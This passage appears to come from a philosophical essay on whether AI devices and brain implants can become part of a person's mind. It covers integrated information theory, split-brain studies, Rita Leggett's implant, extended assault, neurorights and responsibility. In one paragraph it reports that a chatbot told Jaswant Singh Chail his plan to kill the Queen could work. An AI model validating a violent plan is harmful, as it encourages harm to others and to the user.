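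Suppose that Φ is 100 bits for the conscious part of Ruth's brain, and that an implant connects it to an AI system, with 10 bits of effective information across the connection. If the implant is the weakest link in the combined system, the combined Φ is 10 bits, and her brain remains a complex of its own. The combined system would need a Φ above 100 bits to absorb her brain into a larger complex. The implant would have to join her to the AI more strongly than the weakest link within the conscious part of her brain, and the parts of the AI would have to be joined just as strongly to one another. These numbers are invented, because nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain.

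Tononi's 2004 version allows complexes to overlap, so a weak link might leave Ruth's experience as it was and also create a second, much fainter subject made up of her brain and the AI. Later versions rule out overlap and keep only the system with the highest Φ. On those versions, engineers could keep strengthening the link without merging Ruth and the AI into one subject. Then one more connection might raise the combined Φ above Ruth's own, and a single new subject would replace her. Koch has described a similar case in which artificial connections gradually join two people's brains.

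Supporters of the theory also argue that conventional computers integrate very little information, because integration depends on how the physical parts affect one another, not on what the program does. If they are right, a language model on ordinary chips couldn't become part of Ruth's consciousness, however good the link was. Global workspace theory doesn't obviously rule out that possibility, because it is about what a system does with information.

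| Account | What the AI would have to do | Through a screen | Through an implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's timing argument | Keep time with brain cells to within milliseconds | No | Possibly, with a fast and steady link |
| Chalmers's direct availability | Supply information that the person can use without perceiving it | No | Yes, if it works as an extended circuit |
| Global workspace theory | Help to run the workspace, not only send things to it | No | Possibly |
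| Integrated information theory | Form a more integrated system with the brain than the brain forms alone | Almost certainly not | Only with a very strong link, and probably not on an ordinary computer |

The question of whether two subjects would merge arises only if the AI is conscious in its own right, since otherwise there is only one subject. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) states that both theories imply that separate conscious agents arise when the parts of a system lack "massive communication". A conscious AI on a narrow link would therefore remain a second subject, much like a person on the other end of a telephone line. Neither theory specifies how many fibres or bits per second would count as "massive".

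### The brain's own high-speed link

The best available evidence on bandwidth comes from the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, quotes the psychologist Michael Miller as saying it has about 250 million fibres. If each fibre carried ten bits per second, Zheng and Meister's rough figure for a cell in the cortex, together they would carry 2.5 billion bits per second.

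Since 1912, researchers have estimated how long a signal takes to cross between the brain's hemispheres by flashing a light to one side of a person's view and asking them to press a button. When the hemisphere that receives the flash doesn't control the responding hand, the signal has to cross, which adds about three or four milliseconds on average. Brain-wave recordings usually give longer estimates, perhaps 10 to 20 milliseconds, and the thinnest fibres are slower still. So a link that helps unify a normal brain has some delay, though much less than any link that runs through the eyes and hands.

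Surgeons occasionally cut the corpus callosum to control severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere mainly receives visual information from the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech. When an experimenter shows such a patient the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right, the patient reports seeing only "dog", while the left hand draws a fire (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025, *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*). The patient never combines the two words into a hot dog, either in speech or in the drawing.

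One of their own patients, a woman they call TJ, said she felt nothing when they put an object in her left hand. Yet when they touched a finger on that hand, she pointed to the correct place with her left thumb in all 26 trials. When she had to show the matching place on her right hand, she was correct in only four out of 30 trials, no better than guessing. Her right hemisphere felt the touch, but the information didn't reach her left hemisphere.

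A slow link can make up for some of this loss. De Haan and colleagues describe an experiment with a patient called Joe, who saw a digit on his left and couldn't name it. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down for a higher or lower number until he reached the right answer. Picking one of ten digits takes about 3.3 bits, so a few gestures were enough. If each hemisphere was a separate subject, they solved the problem together without becoming a single subject, much as Ruth and a chatbot might. De Haan and colleagues also mention the possibility that Joe knew the digit all along and guessing only helped him to say it.

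### Does cutting the link divide consciousness?

Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga's experiments in the 1960s led many people to believe that cutting the corpus callosum, the main link between the brain's hemispheres, leaves two conscious agents in one head. Tononi accepts this view, and it fits integrated information theory well. In that theory, the cut lowers the integration of the whole brain so far that each hemisphere becomes a complex of its own.

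Other evidence suggests that a split-brain patient remains a single subject. de Haan and colleagues report that patients behave normally in company and say they feel unchanged. They can also tell where a light has flashed anywhere in view, and report it with either hand or in words. Some can judge whether two tilted lines would meet, even when each hemisphere sees only one. *Visual integration across fixation* reports two experiments in which a patient's brain no longer combined the two sides of the visual field automatically, although the patient could still combine them deliberately. The paper presents this as support for the view that the conscious mind stays whole while automatic processing divides.

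Signals might still cross through deeper parts of the brain, which the operation leaves intact. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side. Or the hemispheres might cue each other, for instance through small eye or face movements, which could make two subjects look like one from the outside. De Haan and colleagues, who include people from both sides of the dispute, concluded that the evidence couldn't settle it and that the answer might lie somewhere between one subject and two. The question was still open in 2026, when *Hemispheric disparity theory* proposed that the unity of consciousness is only apparent and doesn't depend on the corpus callosum.

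### How few fibres are enough?

In one recent operation to cut the corpus callosum, the surgeon had to stop early because of a problem with an artery, and left about a centimetre of fibres at the back. If fewer fibres meant less unity, the patient, known as BT, should have lost most of the connection between his hemispheres. Bekir and colleagues expected him to combine what he saw on the two sides, because the fibres at the back are usually associated with vision, but not to do the same with touch and language.

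Instead, he passed every test. He located touches across his hands in ten trials out of ten, compared with three out of eight and four out of 30 for two patients whose surgeons had cut all the fibres. He also judged correctly whether the same number of fingers appeared on both sides of his view in nine trials out of ten, when guessing would give five. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, by Santander, Bekir and colleagues, also reports scans of the patients' brains. Complete cuts had severely disrupted coordinated activity between the hemispheres, but it remained widespread after partial cuts, even in the patient with only one centimetre of fibres intact.

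A centimetre is roughly a tenth of the length of the corpus callosum. If the fibres were spread evenly, BT would have kept about 25 million of them, carrying 250 million bits per second at the same rough rate per fibre as before. BT would still have almost 100,000 times as many fibres as Casey Harrell's speech implant has electrodes.

His case doesn't establish the minimum. An earlier patient, who may have kept a smaller piece, had lost some kinds of transfer but not others, so there could be a critical size. But that patient was probably tested within a year of surgery, and BT about six years after his, so the difference may be due to BT's brain having had longer to reroute its signals. Nobody tested BT soon after the operation, so he might have had the same problems at first. The bedside tests were also short, and BT is only one patient.

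Fernandez quotes Miller as saying that the result could be direct evidence that only a critical section at the back has to be connected for unified consciousness. The tests show only that information crosses between BT's hemispheres well enough for him to name, match and point. If researchers can't agree whether a complete cut divides consciousness, BT's success can't prove that a centimetre of fibres keeps it unified. Miller still asks whether unity is all or nothing, and whether it takes a critical number of fibres.

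To become part of conscious experience, an AI system would probably need more than just as many connections to the brain as the corpus callosum provides between the hemispheres. Most fibres in the corpus callosum join matching areas of two hemispheres that developed together, and BT's brain had used the full link for 22 years before the operation. An AI has no areas that match the brain's, so the lack of a common code between them would still be a problem.

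### Two people with a bridge between their brains

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in Canada in 2006, come closer to being two separate minds that gain a link. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalamuses, the structures that pass most signals from the senses to the cortex. Relatives, doctors and journalists have reported that one twin can tell what the other is seeing or tasting. They have also reported that the twins have different personalities and preferences, which suggests that living tissue connecting two brains can carry sensations without turning two people into one.

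The evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from news reports, documentaries and informal tests. Researchers have published hardly any controlled experiments on what the twins share, and there is no good published estimate of how many fibres cross the bridge or how fast they carry signals. A careful experiment could show that one twin knows what the other sees, but it would be much harder to find out whether they share one experience or have two similar ones.

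## What follows morally if a device counts as part of a person?

People can grieve for a device whether or not it ever shared in their experience. In 2010 Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of NeuroVista's brain implant. Electrodes on the surface of her brain recorded its activity, and a program that had learned her own patterns estimated whether a seizure was coming. A hand-held device warned her so that she could take a drug to prevent it. Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life* reports that she had about three seizures a month before the trial and none during it.

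*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) follows her case through six years of interviews. She said the implant had made her better at making decisions, and she believed she had become one with it. "We were calibrated together," she says in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*.

Then NeuroVista ran out of money. The implant's battery lasted only three years, and the company would no longer be able to help if a wire broke or the wound became infected. Leggett tried to buy the implant, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage to pay for it. She was the last person in the trial to give hers up. Her seizures returned, and years later she still described the implant as "a part of me".

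Her words are good evidence that a device can feel like part of someone and that losing it can do lasting harm, but weaker evidence that her implant was part of her thinking. Although the electrodes were inside her head, the warnings reached her through her eyes and ears, so the implant was more like Ruth's earpiece than Diva's circuit. One patient's record also can't show how well such implants prevent seizures.

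Other people in the trial reacted differently. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of the 15 participants for *Embodiment and Estrangement*. Four felt more confident or more in control. One ignored the warnings. Another became depressed because the device was "always beeping and always red", which kept reminding her of an illness she had preferred not to think about. Only one said that the device had become her, and her words match Leggett's so closely that she is evidently Leggett. Medical Xpress' *Epilepsy brain implant does not transform patients' sense of self* (2021) reports on patients with a different implant who experienced no such change.

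### Taking a device away and failing to maintain it

Gilbert and colleagues suggest that removing the implant may have infringed Leggett's rights, because she lost abilities the implant had given her. They appeal to the right to physical and mental integrity in the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter has no force in Australia, so their argument is about what the law should be. Ienca compares the removal to taking out someone's organ without consent.

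Counting the implant as part of Leggett also addresses only some of her problem. Surgeons already need a patient's consent to operate, whether or not an implant is part of the patient. A right to keep the implant in her head would not have helped Leggett for long, because she also needed someone to replace the battery and repair faults. Rights to integrity mainly forbid interference and rarely oblige anyone to provide maintenance.

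People who depend on dialysis have a strong claim to continued treatment, though nobody thinks the machine is part of them. Leggett's claim could also rest on dependence, and on what a company owes people who let it experiment on their brains. The company could have set aside money for maintenance before the trial began, or arranged for someone else to take over the software.

A company can withdraw an AI assistant without any surgery. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's retirement of its GPT-4o model in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users. It objects that critics treated these users' distress as a sign of unhealthy dependence and not as evidence of what the users had lost. The distress could have been both. If a company shut down Ruth's assistant, she would benefit from a few months' notice and the right to move its records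 to another system.

### Is wrecking someone's laptop an assault?

The philosophers Carter and Palermos argue in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (2016) that damaging a device can be an attack on its user.

1. Intentionally harming a part of a person that is responsible for their mental or other faculties is a personal assault.
2. A device can be such a part if it is well enough integrated into the person's thinking.

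If a device counts as part of a person, intentionally damaging it can be an assault. The argument draws on a British legal precedent under which bodily injury includes injury to the parts of the body "responsible for his mental and other faculties". The precedent names organs, the nervous system and the brain. Carter and Palermos think a part's function matters, not whether it is made of flesh.

They count a device as part of a person only if it and its user interact continuously, each affecting the other. A list of phone numbers doesn't qualify, but a laptop someone uses to work out a problem can. They imagine a hacker whose malware destroys two laptops, one new and one whose owner has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit the way he works. On their view, the hacker has damaged the first owner's property but assaulted the second owner.

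Carter and Palermos's most persuasive example is Neil Harbisson, an artist born unable to see colours. A device attached to his skull turns colours into sounds, and British officials let him wear it in his passport photograph after he argued that it was part of his body. In 2012 police at a demonstration tried to pull it off. Carter and Palermos ask us to suppose that the police had damaged the device and scrambled the sounds he hears for each colour, without touching the rest of him. Calling this mere property damage does seem inadequate.

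An obvious objection is that people can replace a device. Carter and Palermos answer that smashing a bionic arm would still be an assault even if surgeons could easily replace it. They concede that users can now restore a laptop from a backup within a few hours, so attacking the backup or the online account may matter more than attacking the machine. They also expect future devices to adapt so closely to their users that replacing one would require a long period of "technotherapy".

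Their test is a poor fit for some of the people they most want to protect. They point out that people with dementia may depend on their phones far more than others do. But someone who mainly uses a phone to look up names and addresses has a one-way relationship with it, which their test excludes. That person could therefore suffer terribly from losing the phone without having suffered an extended assault, while a healthy programmer who lost a well-arranged laptop would have suffered one.

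### Protection without the metaphysics

*Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition* (Ruiz Rivera, 2026) replies that the idea of extended assault gains us nothing. The idea either only renames damage we already condemn or assumes, mistakenly in Ruiz Rivera's view, that the moral right against assault protects people more strongly than the right against property damage. A slap is an assault, for example, but burning the only copy of a novel that someone spent ten years writing is far worse. We can recognise this without deciding that the manuscript was part of the novelist.

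The law can also protect a device strongly without treating it as part of its owner. In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Chief Justice Roberts joked that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy". Carter and Palermos see the ruling as a step towards their view, though not as a ruling about assault. But the court was protecting the private information on phones, so the case supports Ruiz Rivera's view at least as well.

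Treating the contents of a phone as thoughts could protect them too much. Chatterjee, in *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, holds that the information in mind-extending objects is effectively part of our minds' contents. Human rights law protects freedom of thought unconditionally, so if this were literally true, even a warrant might not entitle police to read a murder suspect's messages. *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law* raises a similar worry that Palermos's later book could lead us to treat thoughts and devices as too much alike.

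Property rights also have a gap, because they protect only owners. Leggett did not own her implant, and Ruth doesn't own the model that runs her assistant. If the company alters the model, it is altering its own property. Carter and Palermos's view would give Ruth a claim even against the owner, but only if the company meant to harm her, and a company that closes an unprofitable service does not mean to harm its users. A contract or a consumer law that guaranteed continued access would help her more than either theory.

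### What do neurorights cover?

Neurorights are rights meant to protect people's brains and mental lives from technology. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) cites Ienca and Andorno's argument that devices which read or stimulate the brain expose gaps in existing human rights. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, rely mainly on existing rights to privacy, health and mental integrity. They think governments are failing to apply these rights, since no country has clear rules for brain implants in healthy people.

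A few places have passed more specific laws. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information obtained from it. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete data a headset had recorded from a former senator's brain. In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their consumer privacy laws protect.

These laws don't require an implant, but their data rules apply only to measurements of the nervous system. California's law expressly excludes anything inferred from other kinds of information. If Ruth's assistant inferred from her messages that she was becoming depressed, that conclusion would not be neural data, though it might reveal much more about her than a recording from a headband. Chile's amendment also requires developers to respect people's mental integrity, and a court could perhaps apply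 that requirement more widely.

Other laws do apply to the assistant. Ordinary privacy law covers Ruth's messages, and the European Union's AI Act bans systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made. European consumer law lets customers leave a contract if an update makes a digital service significantly worse, but that is little help to someone who wants to keep the old version.

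Bublitz and colleagues propose requiring companies to test implants for subtle effects on thought and emotion before selling them to healthy people. Until such a test exists, they want a moratorium on sales. They allow that regulators might extend the test to other digital technologies. Extending it to AI assistants seems sensible, because several of the harms they fear, such as declining skills and compulsive use, don't depend on surgery.

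### Who answers for a joint decision?

People are usually responsible for an action if they chose it freely, could weigh the moral reasons for and against it, and could act on those reasons. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) uses imaginary cases to show that an AI device can help someone meet these conditions or stop them from meeting them. Riku can't read other people's emotions, so he upsets them without noticing. A helmet that recognises emotions lets him know when his behaviour is hurtful, which makes him responsible for it. Reko uses an assistant that gradually takes over his daily decisions until he is no longer really choosing, which makes him less responsible.

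Telakivi and colleagues find it natural to count the helmet as part of Riku, but to see Reko's assistant as something separate that holds him back. This looks suspiciously convenient, since it gives people credit for their devices' successes and excuses them for the failures. Telakivi and colleagues reply that both devices may take part in their users' thinking in the same way, but only the helmet contributes to the abilities that make someone a moral agent. Reko may still deserve some blame if he knew the risks when he chose to start using his assistant.

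The causes of a decision can extend beyond the person held responsible for it. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with a chatbot, which told him that it could work. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, argues that in such cases the delusion can belong to a process that spans the person and the chatbot, rather than to either alone. That may accurately describe how the belief grew, but a court can't punish a process, and in 2023 a judge sentenced Chail to nine years.

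If an AI component were part of its user, its mistakes would seem to be the user's own, just as a lapse of memory is. A company might therefore welcome the idea of the extended mind, because it would make customers responsible for the product's faults. But we hold people less responsible when someone else interferes with their minds, for instance by drugging their coffee. By the same reasoning, Ruth might be responsible for her assistant's familiar errors, while the company would be responsible for changes it made without telling her.

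Suppose Ruth uses the assistant to shortlist job applicants, and an update makes it mark down people who have taken time off to care for children. She follows its advice without noticing the change. The company that released the update is responsible for the fault, and Ruth is responsible for leaving such an important decision unchecked. The rejected applicants shouldn't have to work out whether Ruth or the company was more at fault. They could complain to Ruth's employer, who could then try to recover the cost from the company. We can say all this without deciding whether the assistant is part of Ruth's mind. Telakivi and colleagues report that Clowes, Smart and Heersmink also think the main questions about responsibility, privacy and manipulation can be answered without deciding whether a device is part of someone's mind.

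Who should control an implant is a harder question. *Everyday Cyborgs* asks who should own the software in devices such as pacemakers. Bublitz and colleagues answer that companies should not own parts of people's bodies, a principle they trace to the abolition of slavery. They fear that manufacturers will otherwise charge people monthly subscriptions to use their own implants. The principle is hard to extend to a chatbot because the same model may serve millions of people at once. Ruth has a much better claim to the assistant's records of her life than to the model that reads them.

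### Could part of someone also be someone?

All these arguments assume that only the user can be harmed. That assumption would be false if the AI had interests of its own, for example because it could suffer. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether any AI system can suffer.

Something can be part of a person's thinking and still have interests of its own. Osler mentions long-married couples who remember past events together, each adding details until they have a memory that neither had alone. Clark and Chalmers also allowed that one person's mental states might partly depend on another person's. If a wife is part of her husband's memory in this sense, she keeps all her rights, and he may not erase her recollections because they are inconvenient. An AI could likewise be both part of Ruth's mind and a subject itself, and its usefulness to her would not reduce what she owed it.

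If nobody may own a person, and the AI in Ruth's implant were a person, neither Ruth nor the manufacturer could own it. She and the AI would be more like conjoined twins than like a woman and her hand, and neither should be able to decide alone to separate them.

Giving the AI more freedom would also make it a worse component by Clark's standards. In 2025 Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models have interests. An AI with a much broader right to refuse would not be as reliably available as Otto's notebook. An AI that could never refuse would be more reliably available, but if it had interests, it would have to serve its user even when doing so went against them.

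Some philosophers think one conscious being can't contain another. Hilary Putnam proposed in 1967 that nothing able to feel pain can be made of parts that can each feel pain, because he didn't want a swarm of bees to count as a single suffering creature. Later versions of integrated information theory also rule out overlapping subjects. Ned Block replied to Putnam in 1978 by imagining a traveller who reaches a region of space where the particles of matter are tiny spaceships, whose crews fly them exactly as ordinary particles would move. As the traveller eats and breathes, these ships gradually replace the particles in his body. Block found it hard to believe that the traveller would stop being conscious just because his new parts had conscious crews.

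If Putnam was right, a conscious AI could not be part of what makes Ruth conscious. It could still help her remember, as the wife helps her husband, but she would have to treat it as someone else. Putnam's view also makes a closer union more dangerous. If engineers strengthened the link until Ruth and the AI became one subject, the AI would no longer exist as a separate conscious being, and perhaps neither would Ruth. Both would need to agree beforehand, because they might not exist afterwards to object. Cutting the link later could raise the same problem, since it might end the subject that the union created.

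Engineers could avoid most of these problems by building components that are unlikely to have interests. Ruth's earpiece only has to match a face to a name, which software could do long before people seriously asked whether AI systems might suffer. An assistant that plans, remembers and argues with her could contribute much more to her thinking, but it is also more likely to have interests of its own.
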